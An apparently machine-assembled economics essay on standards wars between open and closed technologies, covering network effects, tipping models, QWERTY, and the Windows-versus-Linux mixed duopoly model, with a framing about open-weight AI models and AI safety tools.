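# When Open Technology Displaces Closed Rivals: Evidence from Standards Wars and Its Bearing on AI Safety Tools

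## What counts as open, and what counts as displacement

Linux is an operating system, the software that runs a computer's hardware and lets other programs use it. Companies and volunteers write it, and anyone may copy it, change it and pass on the result for free. Microsoft sells its best-known rival, Windows, and keeps most of the underlying code private. Economists call a market contest between incompatible technologies a standards war, and they have studied such contests since the 1980s, in fields from videotape to mobile telephony.

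Linux leads Windows on websites but trails it on desktop computers. W3Techs' *Usage statistics of Linux for websites* (2026), which excludes sites whose operating system it cannot identify, reports that Linux ran 61.7% of websites in July 2026. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of operating systems for websites* (2026) shows Windows falling from 32.8% of websites in January 2015 to 8.3% in July 2026. On desktop computers, Windows had 76.36% in September 2026 and Linux had 4.54%, according to StatCounter estimates based on page views, which Galov cites in *Mobile and Desktop Operating Systems Market Share*. Galov warns that a classification error in mid-2026 moved the Windows figure by more than fifteen points before StatCounter corrected it, but even an error of that size would leave Windows far ahead.

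Linux had the same core code and licence in both markets and cost nothing in either, so neither openness nor price can by itself explain the difference. The explanation has to lie in something that did differ, such as who chose the system, which other programs they needed, or how much money and effort switching would take. Testing such explanations on Linux and other technologies requires care with the words "open" and "displacement", because people use both loosely.

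### Four meanings of "open"

Farrell and Simcoe (2011) observe in *Four Paths to Compatibility* that all sides in a dispute over standards tend to claim the word "open." Customers call a product open if they can count on competing suppliers later. A platform is a base product on which others build, as app makers build on a phone's operating system. Its owner calls it open if outsiders may build for it while the owner keeps control of it. Members of standards bodies call a specification open if an accredited body has endorsed it, and open-source programmers call software open if they can access its code.

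These usages rest on four properties, and a technology can have some without the others. One is readable and reusable code, which characterises open-source software. The licence lets anyone read the source code (the text that programmers write), change it and redistribute it. Some licences add a condition called copyleft, which requires anyone who distributes a changed version to publish its code too. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2016), which Google funded, compares copyleft to a built-in "right to fork", meaning a right to start a separate version from the same code.

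An open standard is a published specification that any firm may implement, and firms can do so without sharing their code. Competing web browsers can display the same pages because they follow the same standards. A technology can also be partly open. Microsoft publishes what outside programmers need to write for Windows without asking permission, which Farrell and Simcoe call vertical openness. But a program written for Windows won't run on other systems without extra work, so Windows lacks what they call horizontal openness.

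Openness also depends on who decides on changes. A consortium is a group of firms or states that develop a technology together, and its product may be open or proprietary. Some standards bodies admit anyone interested, while others charge high fees and admit only chosen firms. *How open is open enough?* (West, 2003) compared four kinds of computer platform as they stood in 1990 and found that all four, including IBM's mainframes and Windows, published their programming interfaces. Only two licensed their source code, and a consortium controlled the interfaces in only one.

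Finally, a product can be free to use without being open in any other sense. When Microsoft released its browser, Internet Explorer, it promised that the product would always be free. Netscape, which made a rival browser, replied that its own products would always be open. Varian recounts this exchange in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* and judges that Microsoft had the stronger position.

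The table places four technologies on these properties. "Closed" or "proprietary" describes a technology whose owner decides who may use, change or inspect it.

| | Readable, reusable code or design | Published specification | Shared governance | Free use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | Yes | Yes, for programs that run on it | Yes, among many companies and individuals | Yes |
| Android | Yes, for the base system | Yes, for app makers | No, Google decides | Base system only; Google's own apps carry conditions |
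| Airbus airliners | No | No | Yes, among the partners in the original consortium | No |
| Typical open-weight AI model | Weights yes, training data often not | Usually enough to run the model | No, one developer decides | Usually, sometimes with limits on use |

Android, Google's operating system for phones, combines open code with one company's control. European governments pooled their aircraft industries to create Airbus, which sells a product as proprietary as any Boeing. Most platforms may end up as mixed cases like these. Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne (2008), in *Opening Platforms*, distinguish the sponsors who develop a platform's technology from the providers who bring it to users. They argue that both shared and proprietary platforms tend towards central control of the technology, with several firms serving the users.

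AI models fit the older categories badly. A developer trains a model by running a program that adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's output fits a large body of data. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, even if the developer hasn't published the data or the training code. The Open Source Initiative's rule for software requires the code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* explains that the organisation could not simply reuse this rule because, when work on the definition began, nobody had a clear answer to what that form is for an AI system.

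The security technologist Schneier disputes its answer in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, arguing that the training data are a model's real source code, so a definition that lets developers keep the data secret makes no sense. This objection is strong if the purpose of openness is to let people rebuild a model or audit how it was made, but weaker if the purpose is to let them run and adapt it, which they can do with the weights alone. Governments have mostly avoided the dispute by grading openness. According to the analyst firm RedMonk, a text from the G7 group of large economies sorts AI projects into four tiers based on which of five components, including the weights, the developer releases.

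A developer's loss of control after an open release matters more for models than for most software. The developer cannot recall the weights, and users can remove the model's built-in safeguards by training it further, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out. A closed lab can still correct or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

### Three measures of displacement

Displacement is a fall in a rival technology's share of use, its share of revenue, or its control of the leading edge, meaning the ability to release the best version first and set the direction that others follow. People often treat these as the same thing, and an invented example shows why they should be kept separate.

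Suppose that 100 engineering offices each pay $1,000 a year for a closed program that calculates the loads on bridges. Then a free, open program appears. Five years later, 70 offices use the open program and pay $100 a year each for support, or $7,000 in all. The other 30, which do the hardest jobs, still use the closed program. Its owner now charges them $4,000 each, or $120,000 in all, a fifth more than it used to earn from all 100 offices. The owner spends part of this money on research, and the closed program gets new methods of calculation a year before volunteers reproduce them in the open one. The open program has displaced the closed one if we count users, since it has 70% of them, but it earns less than 6% of the revenue and still gets new methods later.

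West explains why use and revenue diverge. A platform's owner must share the returns with buyers and partner firms to get the platform adopted, which leaves less for the owner. Open-source software lies at one end of this trade-off, with the widest possible adoption and the fewest ways to charge for it. West adds that researchers have mostly measured success by adoption or market share because profit data are harder to get, although profit matters more to managers. The Linux figures above all measure adoption or market share. Revenue can also mislead, because a free product has few sales by design and the money it generates may be earned in a neighbouring market such as hardware or support.

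Rough numbers exist on all three for AI models. OpenRouter is a service that lets customers switch among many models. Between May and September 2025, closed models accounted for close to 80% of the tokens processed there (tokens are the word fragments by which sellers meter use) and nearly 96% of the revenue, according to research by Nagle and Yue that MIT Sloan describes. In a 2026 snapshot by the investor Tunguz, open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens that he could classify as open or closed. That is a large reversal in use, but OpenRouter carries only about 1% of world spending on running models and attracts the customers most willing to try open ones. Token counts also can't show whether revenue shifted with use. At the leading edge, the UK government's AI institute found the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according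 to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

### The economic vocabulary

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as other people adopt it. The effect is direct when users deal with one another, as with Varian's example of the fax machine, which is useless to its owner until somebody else has one. The effect is indirect when it works through other products. As more people buy DVD players, studios release more films on disc, which makes each player more valuable. Films and players are complements, meaning that each becomes more valuable when the other gets cheaper or better. Printers and ink are also complements, which is why a manufacturer may sell the printer cheaply and earn its profit on the cartridges.

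A technology's installed base is the users it already has. A games console in twenty million living rooms has a large installed base, so studios write games for it. A switching cost is what a user must spend or lose to change technologies. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, mentions the trouble of moving a bank account and the air miles a traveller loses by changing airline. These costs vary widely between products. Varian notes that a driver can switch from a Ford to a General Motors car with almost no trouble, whereas someone who leaves Windows for Linux may have to convert documents, replace applications and learn a new system. This is a serious deterrent for an office worker with years of files, and it is one possible explanation for the desktop result.

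Users can sometimes avoid choosing between competing technologies by multi-homing or by using a converter. Multi-homing means using two or more of the technologies at once, as shops do when they accept several brands of payment card. A converter lets users of one technology work with another, as a travel adapter does for plugs. Varian gives the software example of Samba, an open-source program that lets machines running Unix, the family of systems on which Linux is modelled, join Microsoft networks. Both arrangements reduce the pressure to switch to the largest network, because people can reach it without giving up the smaller one. But the owner of a technology may be able to prevent this. Farrell and Simcoe recount that Atari built a converter so that its customers could play Nintendo's games, but Nintendo stopped it by asserting intellectual property in a chip inside each game.

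A sponsor is a party with enough control over a technology to profit from investing in its adoption. Sony, for example, built a Blu-ray player into its PlayStation console to help that disc format compete with HD-DVD. Klemperer argued in 2005 that in markets with network effects, a technology with a single owner to promote it has an advantage over "open" alternatives without one, and gave Microsoft and Linux as his examples. Two decades later, his example holds for desktops but not for web servers. Either sponsorship matters less than he thought, or Linux on servers effectively had sponsors in the companies that gained from its spread without owning it.

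All of this concerns what a product is worth to its users, whereas economies of scale concern what it costs to make. A chip factory can cost billions of dollars while one more chip costs a few dollars, so the average cost falls as output rises. A learning curve is also a fall in unit cost, but it comes from the experience a producer accumulates as its total output to date grows. A joiner's tenth cabinet takes fewer hours than the first, even if the workshop is no bigger.

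Varian calls network effects "demand-side economies of scale" to stress their similarity to economies of scale in production. In software the two often reinforce each other, since each sale both spreads the cost of writing the program and makes it more attractive to the next buyer. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) argues that if buyers could bargain as a group, a network effect would simply be an economy of scale, because the gain per buyer grows with the size of the group. But buyers rarely can, so each has to guess what the others will do, whereas a buyer can judge a low price without guessing.

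The distinction matters in practice for a small open rival. A converter can give it access to a large competitor's network but does not lower its costs. Firms that share development costs can each spend less, but they may still find that nobody wants to be the first to adopt the result.

### Two contests in AI

Open and closed technology compete in two areas of AI, and people easily confuse the two contests. The first is over safety tools, meaning the software, datasets and formats that people use to test, audit, filter, monitor or interpret AI models. Open tools compete with closed ones that vendors sell or AI companies build for themselves. The second is over AI development as a whole, where open-weight models and the groups behind them compete with closed frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability and keep the weights private.

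The contest between open and closed safety tools does not determine the outcome of the contest between open and closed models, or vice versa. A frontier lab can run an open-source test on a model whose weights it will never release, so open tools could become the industry standard while closed labs kept the revenue and the technical lead. Open-weight models could also take most of the market while the companies deploying them bought proprietary filters and monitoring.

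Testing tools and leading models also differ in cost. A small team can write a useful testing tool, but training a leading model requires a very large outlay before it earns any revenue. According to *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*, closed developers recover this outlay through per-token charges, subscriptions and customisation fees. A developer that gives its weights away cannot stop other firms from selling access to the same model, so it needs another way to pay for the next one.

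## How network effects can tip a market

When a product has network effects, each person's best choice depends on what other people choose. Each new adopter makes a technology more attractive to others, so one technology can pull ahead of its rivals, which economists call tipping. The market can therefore settle on a technology that many users would not have picked on their own. Economists worked out most of this theory in the 1980s. One result that bears directly on open technology is that a technology whose owner profits from its spread can beat a better one that nobody owns.

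### The adoption game

Farrell and Klemperer analyse a game in which two groups of users choose between technologies A and B. Suppose the groups are two departments of a company, and A and B are word processors that cannot read each other's files. Department 1 prefers A and Department 2 prefers B, but they exchange documents all day. The table gives invented yearly benefits in thousands of dollars, with Department 1's figure first.

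| | Department 2 chooses A | Department 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Department 1 chooses A | 10, 7 | 4, 4 |
| Department 1 chooses B | 1, 1 | 7, 10 |

If Department 2 chooses B, Department 1 gets 7 by also choosing B and 4 by staying with its favourite, A. The same holds in reverse for Department 2 if Department 1 chooses A. Farrell and Klemperer call network effects strong when every group would rather do what the others do, whatever its own taste. "All adopt A" and "all adopt B" are then both equilibria, meaning that no group can gain by changing its choice alone. If shared files mattered less, and a department alone with its favourite got 8 instead of 4, each would choose its favourite and the company would use both programs.

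The departments can get stuck with the worse program even if they agree on which is better. Suppose each gets 10 if everyone uses A and 7 if everyone uses B. "All adopt B" is still an equilibrium, because a department that switched to A on its own would drop from 7 to 4. An open technology can fail in this way even if every user would prefer it.

A new product with no rival faces a similar obstacle. Shy (2010), in *A Short Survey of Network Economics*, explains it with a telephone service. To put numbers on his model, suppose the most eager customer would pay $100 a month for a phone that reaches everybody in town, the least eager would pay nothing, and the rest are spread evenly in between. A phone that reaches half the town is worth half as much to each of them. At $16 a month, the service can hold steady with 20% of the town or with 80%. The lower level is fragile because if a few subscribers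 leave, the phone loses value and the others leave too, but if a few more join, growth continues up to 80%.

Shy calls the lower level the critical mass. Cutting the price to $9 a month reduces it to 10%, and in this model a free service needs no critical mass. But even free software usually takes time to install and learn, which has the same effect as a price.

### A model of the tipping point

A small model can illustrate how large a lead a technology needs. The model is not a published result, although Shy works through a similar one with two brands and buyers whose tastes differ.

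Users choose between A and B. Each has a personal taste for A over B, and these tastes spread evenly from −t to t, so a large t means that people differ a lot. The letter d stands for A's net advantage in quality and price, g for the strength of the network effect, and x for A's share of users. A user picks A if

taste + d + g(2x − 1) > 0

The term 2x − 1 is A's share minus B's. It runs from −1, when everybody uses B, to 1, when everybody uses A. Given the current share, the share of people who would now pick A is

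(t + d + g(2x − 1)) / 2t

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1.

Take t = 1, g = 3 and d = 0, so that the technologies are equally good and the network effect outweighs anyone's taste. If 60% of people use A, 80% would now choose it, and once 80% have it, everyone would. If 40% use A, only 20% would now choose it, and after that nobody. The dividing line is 50%. This is the tipping point, the share above which a technology keeps growing and below which it shrinks. Whenever g is larger than t,

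tipping point = 1/2 − d / (2(g − t))

With t = 1 and g = 3, A's tipping point is 25% if d = 1, 50% if d = 0 and 75% if d = −1. A better product needs a smaller initial share, but it can take over from a share of zero only if d exceeds 2. With d = 1.9, the tipping point is 2.5%, and a single loyal community might be enough to start the growth. Farrell and Klemperer mention Intel chief executive Andy Grove's rule of thumb that an incompatible improvement must be "ten times better".

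The outcome is different if g is smaller than t, because some users then care more about their own taste than about the crowd. The technologies coexist, and A's share settles at

x = 1/2 + d / (2(t − g))

provided that this lies between 0 and 1. With t = 1, g = 0.5 and d = 0.2, A ends up with 70%. If it starts at 90%, its share falls to 80%, then 75%, and so on towards 70%. If it starts at 10%, it climbs to 40%, then 55%, and approaches the same level from below. An early lead therefore makes no lasting difference. The network effect still matters, because without it the same advantage would have given A only 60%. A large enough advantage can also take the whole market without any tipping point. With d = 0.6 the formula gives 110%, which means that everyone chooses A.

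So whether a market tips depends on both g and t. Converters and multi-homing reduce g, while specialised needs raise t. Farrell and Klemperer add that several products can survive if people care mainly about what their own circle uses. They cite Apple as a minority product that lasted because it differed enough from its rivals.

The model leaves out switching costs and price setting. Shy lets two firms choose their prices, and to keep both brands in the market he assumes an even weaker network effect, less than half of t in the notation above. In his version both brands survive, but the firm with the larger installed base charges more and earns more revenue.

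### Expectations and compatibility

People who buy a product to keep for years also care about its future market share, which they have to guess. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modeled this guess. Buyers form expectations about the size of each network, firms decide how much to sell, and buyers then compare prices with what they think each network will be worth. Katz and Shapiro kept only the outcomes in which buyers guessed correctly.

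Several such outcomes are possible with the same costs and tastes. In one, identical firms share the market equally. In others, buyers' expectations alone make one firm far larger than its rivals or give it the whole market.

A monopolist in this model can even earn less than it would if it shared the market with a competitor. Buyers know that a monopolist will charge high prices and end up with a small network, so they won't pay much to join, and the monopolist cannot credibly promise to behave differently. This gives a company a reason to open its technology, because if other firms can supply the product too, competition will hold down later prices and early buyers can expect a large network. Farrell and Klemperer list this among the ways an owner can win buyers' confidence.

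If buyers expect everyone to pick the best deal, the best deal wins, and competition works about as well as it would between compatible products. But buyers may expect the winner to be the firm that won before, the one with the most money, or the one that controls an important complement. According to Farrell and Klemperer, a firm that benefits from such expectations can hold the market with an inferior product, as long as the inferiority doesn't change what people expect. Its rivals gain nothing from small improvements, so their best hope is a breakthrough large enough that people would adopt it regardless of what they expected others to do.

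Katz and Shapiro also asked when firms will make their products compatible. Total sales are highest when all products work together. But compatibility removes the large firm's advantage, so firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist it and small firms tend to want it.

Every firm involved must normally consent to a joint standard, but one firm can build an adapter by itself. In the 1960s Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframe computers run software written for IBM's. Like Honeywell, an open newcomer usually has little to lose from compatibility and can often create it without the incumbent's permission, unless the incumbent can legally block the adapter, as Nintendo did.

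### Bandwagons, inertia and chance

The two departments in the adoption game choose at the same time, but in 1985 Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied what happens when users choose one after another. Suppose again that both departments would be better off with A but now use B. If Department 1 switches, Department 2 does best by following. Department 1 can work this out in advance, so it switches and starts a bandwagon that eliminates the worse equilibrium.

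Farrell and Klemperer point out that this reasoning is fairly convincing for two users but much less so for thousands. Each user would have to see every earlier choice and trust everyone later in the line to reason the same way. Users also have to know what the others want. Farrell and Saloner found that when users don't know this, an industry can stay with an old technology even though every firm in it would gain from changing, a problem they called excess inertia. Talking beforehand doesn't always prevent it. In later work, Farrell and Saloner compared such users to penguins that all want to dive for fish, while each fears that the first one in will meet a predator.

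Even a slight fear of going first can stop users from switching to a new technology. Farrell and Klemperer describe a model by Ostrovsky and Schwarz in which users plan when to switch but cannot control the exact moment. In an example with two users, being alone on the new technology costs a user $7 an hour compared with both staying on the old one. Being alone on the old technology costs $5 an hour compared with both having switched. Each user then wants to delay a little longer whenever the chance of being first is above 5/12. One of them must be first, so at least one always has a chance of 1/2 or more and wants to wait. As a result, neither switches, although both would gain if both did.

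Markets can also switch to a new technology too readily. People who adopt it have no reason to consider the loss to users of the old technology, whose network stops growing. So if an open technology displaces a closed one, existing users may lose more than new users gain.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, first set out a model of how chance can decide which technology wins, and the best-known version followed in 1989. Users in the model arrive one at a time and choose the technology that is worth more to them at that moment. In an invented example, half of all users prefer A and half prefer B. Getting their favourite is worth 3 to them, and each earlier user of a technology adds 1 to its value. At first everyone follows their own taste, and the lead shifts with the order of arrival. Once either technology is four users ahead, everyone who arrives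 later chooses it, even those who prefer the other. This takes sixteen arrivals on average. If 60% of users prefer B, A still captures the market about one time in six.

The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* applies Arthur's framework to railway gauges. A railway gains from using the same gauge as connecting lines, so the gauges chosen for a few early lines can affect the choices for many later ones.

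Users in Arthur's model care only about the people who adopted a technology before them. Farrell and Klemperer think this fits a learning curve better than most network effects, since the owner of a fax machine also benefits from people who buy one later. But the better technology may not benefit when users look ahead. If they expect the leader to keep growing, they will compare a small network as it is today with a large one as it will be in ten years. An early lead then matters even more than in Arthur's model.

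### The sponsor's advantage

Since early users have so much influence, a company that expects to profit later has a reason to pay to attract them now. *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro, 1986) examines how this affects competition between two technologies. If neither has a sponsor to make such payments, the one that is better today is likely to win. If only one has a sponsor, that one has an advantage and may win even if it is inferior. If both have sponsors, the one that will be better later has the advantage.

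The sponsor uses penetration pricing, which means selling cheaply at first to attract users and charging more once they have made the network valuable. Suppose equal numbers of people buy in year one and year two. Supplying A, the sponsored product, costs $10 per user, and supplying B, the open one, costs $8. The products are equally good. Competing suppliers sell B at cost, so its price is $8 in both years. In year two, newcomers would pay $7 extra to join a network that includes the first year's users.

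If A wins the first year, its sponsor can charge almost $15 in the second, because B costs $8 and A's larger network is worth another $7 to buyers. That gives the sponsor a profit of nearly $5 per user, so it can sell A for $7 in the first year, at a loss of $3. The first year's buyers know that later buyers will follow them either way, so they choose A because it is a dollar cheaper. The second year's buyers choose A because the first year's did. The sponsor earns nearly $2 overall for each pair of users, one from each year, and the market adopts A even though it costs more to supply than B.

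No supplier of B can respond in the same way. A firm that sold B for $6 in year one would lose $2 per user, and it could never earn the money back because its competitors would still be selling B at $8 in year two. This is the main theoretical handicap of an unsponsored open technology. Competition keeps its price low, so no supplier can count on later profits to cover early discounts.

A sponsor can also offer a refund if the network stays small, which removes the risk of adopting first. Such contracts should solve the coordination problem in theory, but Farrell and Klemperer note that they seem uncommon, perhaps because buyers suspect fine print or doubt that a new firm could pay. An unsponsored technology has nobody to offer such a refund.

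The sponsor's advantage has several limits. The sponsor has to forecast its later profits and borrow against them. If the rival product is free, the sponsor may have to pay people to take its own, and some will take the money and never use the product. Opening a technology can even be an advantage when later users decide the outcome, because early buyers of a closed product may fear that its price will rise and drive those users away. Farrell and Klemperer consider this case relatively rare, and on balance they expect unequal access to future profits to favour established or sponsored products. A laboratory test of the 1986 model, *An Experimental Market with Network Effects and One Sponsored Seller* (2003), found mixed support for the model's predictions.

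An open technology can sometimes get the same help from other sources. One large user can start a bandwagon, since its move changes everyone else's incentives more than a small user's would. Rapid market growth also helps, because new users soon outnumber the installed base. A company that sells a complement, such as servers, can act as a sponsor without owning the technology, because it can spend money now and will profit from later adoption.

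### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of a market supposedly tipping the wrong way. David (1985), in *Clio and the economics of QWERTY*, argued that QWERTY won through accidents of history and then became too entrenched for better layouts such as Dvorak to replace. He attributed this to three features of typing. Typists' skills had to match their machines, which he called technical interrelatedness. Economies of scale made it cheaper to train typists on one common layout. Retraining people who had already learned to type was costly, which he called "quasi-irreversibility".

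One of the accidents David describes was a prominent typing contest, won by an especially good typist who happened to use QWERTY. This mechanism is close to Arthur's, in which later choices magnify a small early event.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) disputed the premise that QWERTY is worse than other layouts. They reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the record of early competition between keyboards, and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. Typing contests and competition among manufacturers were vigorous, so they argued that the layout had won a fair test. They also argued that a market has not failed if the better design did not yet exist when people chose.

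Farrell and Klemperer distinguish whether QWERTY was the best choice at the time from whether people should switch today, two questions that the dispute tends to merge. Trained typists may sensibly refuse to switch even if Dvorak is somewhat better, because they would have to retrain. New typists have nothing to unlearn, so their behaviour is more informative. If QWERTY is 5% slower and a typist spends a fifth of the working day typing, Dvorak would be worth about 1% of earnings to a beginner. Since beginners learn QWERTY anyway, the network effect must be worth at least that much to them.

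This calculation assumes that Dvorak is faster, which Liebowitz and Margolis deny. Farrell and Klemperer partly answer them by pointing out that QWERTY and its close variants have persisted almost everywhere, despite differences between languages and changes in typing technology. If network effects were weak, the layout would have to be remarkably well suited to very different conditions. Kay (2013) defends something close to that position in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, arguing that QWERTY and relatives such as AZERTY and QWERTZ were each highly efficient adaptations to the needs and technical problems of their own setting.

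The QWERTY case is therefore weak evidence that markets choose inferior technologies, but better evidence that a standard can last a century without being tested again. In the 1880s nobody could own a keyboard that had not yet been invented, so nobody had a reason to pay typists to wait for it. Farrell and Klemperer doubt that waiting would have been worthwhile, but they also doubt that the market did much to test whether it would have been. By the same reasoning, a closed product's long dominance does not show that it is the best available or that an open rival would be better.

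### What the models leave undetermined

A model with several equilibria does not predict which one will occur. With t = 1, g = 3 and d = 1 in the illustrative model, A fails if it has 20% of users and takes over if it has 30%. How it would get from 20% to 30% depends on factors outside the equations, such as who moves first, what people expect and who is willing to lose money. The model also needs values for g and t, which are hard to measure before a market has tipped. A small error in either can change the forecast from a takeover to a failure.

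The theory of tipping is hard to test. Farrell and Klemperer observe that it predicts large effects from small early events, and that a market that tips once supplies very little data. Some story about expectations can explain almost any winner. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that software markets have mostly followed product quality, as judged by trade reviewers. The economist Timothy Bresnahan replies that this was true only in rare periods when the contest was wide open, and that even then quality was necessary but not sufficient for success.

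Liebowitz and Margolis also object that the models treat direct and indirect network effects as if they had the same consequences. The difference may matter for an open technology. A free program that lacks applications can gain them if a few firms write some, but a messaging service without users needs the users themselves to switch to it.

In all these models, tipping refers to a technology's share of users or sales. Revenue depends on who owns the winning technology. In the two-year example, A's buyers pay $22 per pair of users, and part of that is profit for the sponsor. If B had won, they would have paid $16, and no supplier would have earned more than its costs. An open technology can therefore win every user without producing any profit to pay for its next version. The models mostly take the quality of each technology as given, so they are little help in predicting who would develop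 an open technology after it wins.

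## How a company competes with a free rival

In the two-year example, the sponsor won by selling below cost until its network was large. This is harder against a free product, because a company would have to pay people to undercut it. But the company can still charge less than its product would fetch today to have more users later. In *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly*, Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat (2003) modeled whether this would be enough to protect Windows from Linux. They call the market a mixed duopoly because only one of its two suppliers seeks a profit. They use the names Windows and Linux mostly as a metaphor, so the model could also fit other companies whose rival gives its product away.

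### The model

The same number of new users arrives in each period. Each person either buys Windows or downloads Linux for free. People's benefit from an operating system is spread evenly from almost none to its full value.

Each system becomes more valuable as more people choose it, because users report faults and outside programmers prefer to write for a system with many users. It becomes less valuable as more people choose its rival, because those programmers then have less time for it. One number, y, records which system is ahead:

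y = Windows users to date − s × Linux users to date

The parameter s measures how much each user helps improve Linux, relative to how much each user helps improve Windows. It could be above 1 because a Linux user who finds a fault can repair the code, whereas a Windows user can only report it to Microsoft. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat do not estimate s.

Newcomers compare the two systems as they are now. Let v stand for the extra amount that the keenest newcomer would pay to have Windows instead of Linux, which rises with y. If Windows costs p, then

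share of newcomers who buy Windows = 1 − p/v

If v is $100 and Windows costs $50, half of the newcomers buy it. If v is zero or less, nobody will pay for Windows. Windows starts ahead, so v is positive at first. An extra copy costs Microsoft nothing to make, and the company sets its prices to maximise its total future profits, giving less weight to later ones.

### Why Windows survives

A company that cared only about today's profit would charge half of v and sell to half of the newcomers. If s is above 1, that price slowly ruins the company, because the half that takes Linux adds more to Linux than the other half adds to Windows. To keep y steady, Microsoft needs a share of s/(1 + s) of each new group of users, which is 64% if s is 9/5 and 90% if s is 9.

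Microsoft can always reach this share while Windows is ahead, since almost everyone takes the better system when its price is close to zero. It also has a reason to do so. Suppose Windows' lead has shrunk to $10. A price of $5 would bring in $250 from every 100 newcomers, and a price of $4 would bring in $240. At $4, Microsoft would give up 4% of its revenue for the period but win 60 newcomers instead of 50, which makes Windows more valuable to the next group. So charging high prices for a while and then leaving the market is never Microsoft's most profitable strategy.

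Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat conclude that the two systems coexist in the long run if s is above 1. If s is 1 or less, y keeps rising and Linux's value to newcomers falls towards zero, so Windows drives Linux out. Linux does not drive out a forward-looking Microsoft that starts ahead in either case, however fast Linux improves. Linux could be the better system if everyone used it, but it never gets enough users to become so.

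In the model, Microsoft's pricing alone keeps Linux from taking over. This differs from the usual account of lock-in because nobody has switching costs, and newcomers would gain nothing immediate by coordinating their choices.

### A worked example

In the 2003 paper's example, the potential value of a system, meaning the most it could be worth to the keenest user, is 2 for Windows and 3 for Linux. The discount rate is 5% per period and s is 9/5. The market can then rest at two values of y, 1/2 and 8.

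When y is exactly 1/2, newcomers find the two systems equally valuable, and Microsoft could stay in the market only by giving Windows away forever. This state is unstable. If y is slightly higher, Microsoft can rebuild its lead, but if y is lower, nobody will pay for Windows and Linux takes over.

The other state, 8, is stable. If y starts above 1/2, Microsoft's best prices bring it to 8. From then on, nine of every fourteen newcomers buy Windows and five take Linux. Five Linux users count as much as nine Windows users when s is 9/5, so y stays the same even though both systems keep gaining users.

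If the values are in hundreds of dollars, the paper's formulas give a stable state in which Microsoft charges about $60 and earns an average of $38 per newcomer, including those who choose Linux. A short-sighted Microsoft would charge $83 and earn $42 at first, but y would then fall by 0.4 per period and reach 1/2 after about 19 periods. Without Linux, the price would approach $100 and the profit $50.

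If Linux learns faster, so that s is 9, Microsoft has to win 90% of newcomers to hold its position. It therefore cuts the price to about $15 and earns only $14 per newcomer. Linux attracts fewer new users than before but costs Microsoft almost two-thirds of its revenue. Linux is thus a stronger competitor, even though market share alone would suggest a weaker one.

### How Linux can win

The result reverses if Microsoft ignores future profit entirely. It then always sells to half of the newcomers, and Linux eventually overtakes Windows whenever s is above 1. But any concern for future profit is enough to keep Windows in the market. The more patient Microsoft is, the larger Windows's lead, and a perfectly patient Microsoft would push Linux out of the market.

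A positive unit cost can also reverse the result if s is large. Suppose that, in the example, each copy of Windows costs Microsoft $50 to sell or support, which limits how far it can cut the price. Nobody values Windows at more than $200, so at most 75% of newcomers will pay a price that covers the cost. But if s is 3 or more, Microsoft needs at least 75% of newcomers to keep its lead, so it loses ground in every period until it has to leave. With a unit cost, Linux can survive even if s is below 1.

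Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat also consider customers who would have bought Windows but have committed to Linux, such as government offices ordered to use open software. Microsoft cannot win these customers at any price. By the paper's formula, it has to leave the market once they make up more than 1/(1 + s) of each new group, which is 36% if s is 9/5 and 10% if s is 9. A government can therefore change the outcome without buying for the whole market. But if s is small, its commitment may keep an inferior system in the market and leave society worse off.

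### What changed in the 2006 version

The BBVA Foundation's edition of the paper, *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006), makes Windows's market position less secure than it is in the 2003 model. The 2003 model counts old sales as much as recent ones, but in the 2006 model the influence of past sales fades at a constant rate. Even if Microsoft won every newcomer, y could not rise above 1 divided by that rate. If newcomers would still prefer Linux at that ceiling, Microsoft has to leave the market, whatever the value of s.

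In the 2003 example, Windows would be at risk only if past sales lost influence at a rate above 2, which is more than 86% within one period. If Linux's potential were so high that Windows needed a y above 5 to match it, a rate of 0.2 would be enough to put Windows at risk. An installed base therefore protects a company less in a field where products go out of date quickly.

The basic model in the 2006 version assumes that s is above 1, and the case in which Windows drives Linux out comes up only in the discussion of government commitments to Linux. The paper also drops the numerical example and replaces the analysis of unit costs with a short remark about fixed costs. The main result still holds when the effect of past sales fades slowly enough. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat use it against the popular argument that a "swarm" of volunteers will beat any company because so many people are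 looking for faults. They reply that a company, unlike a swarm, can plan ahead.

The paper also compares the model with data on server software in 2001. In the model, illegal copying helps Windows because people who copy it still add to its user base. Across 45 countries, Linux sold less relative to Windows where piracy was more common, but the link was not statistically significant at the 5% level. In a smaller sample of 22 countries, Linux did better where government organisations promoted open-source software. This fits the result about committed customers, although governments may also promote Linux because it is already popular. Neither comparison tests the central claim that Microsoft's forward-looking prices kept Windows ahead.

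### Competition over applications

Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat treat the supply of applications as a by-product of the number of users. Economides and Katsamakas (2006), in *Two-Sided Competition of Proprietary vs. Open Source Technology Platforms*, also model the companies that make the applications. The owner of a closed platform sets a price for users and a fee for application makers. The fee can be negative, meaning the owner pays the application makers. Microsoft, for example, gives them free information and builds functions into Windows that their programs can use. An open platform charges neither group, but its users may have to spend time and money learning and installing it.

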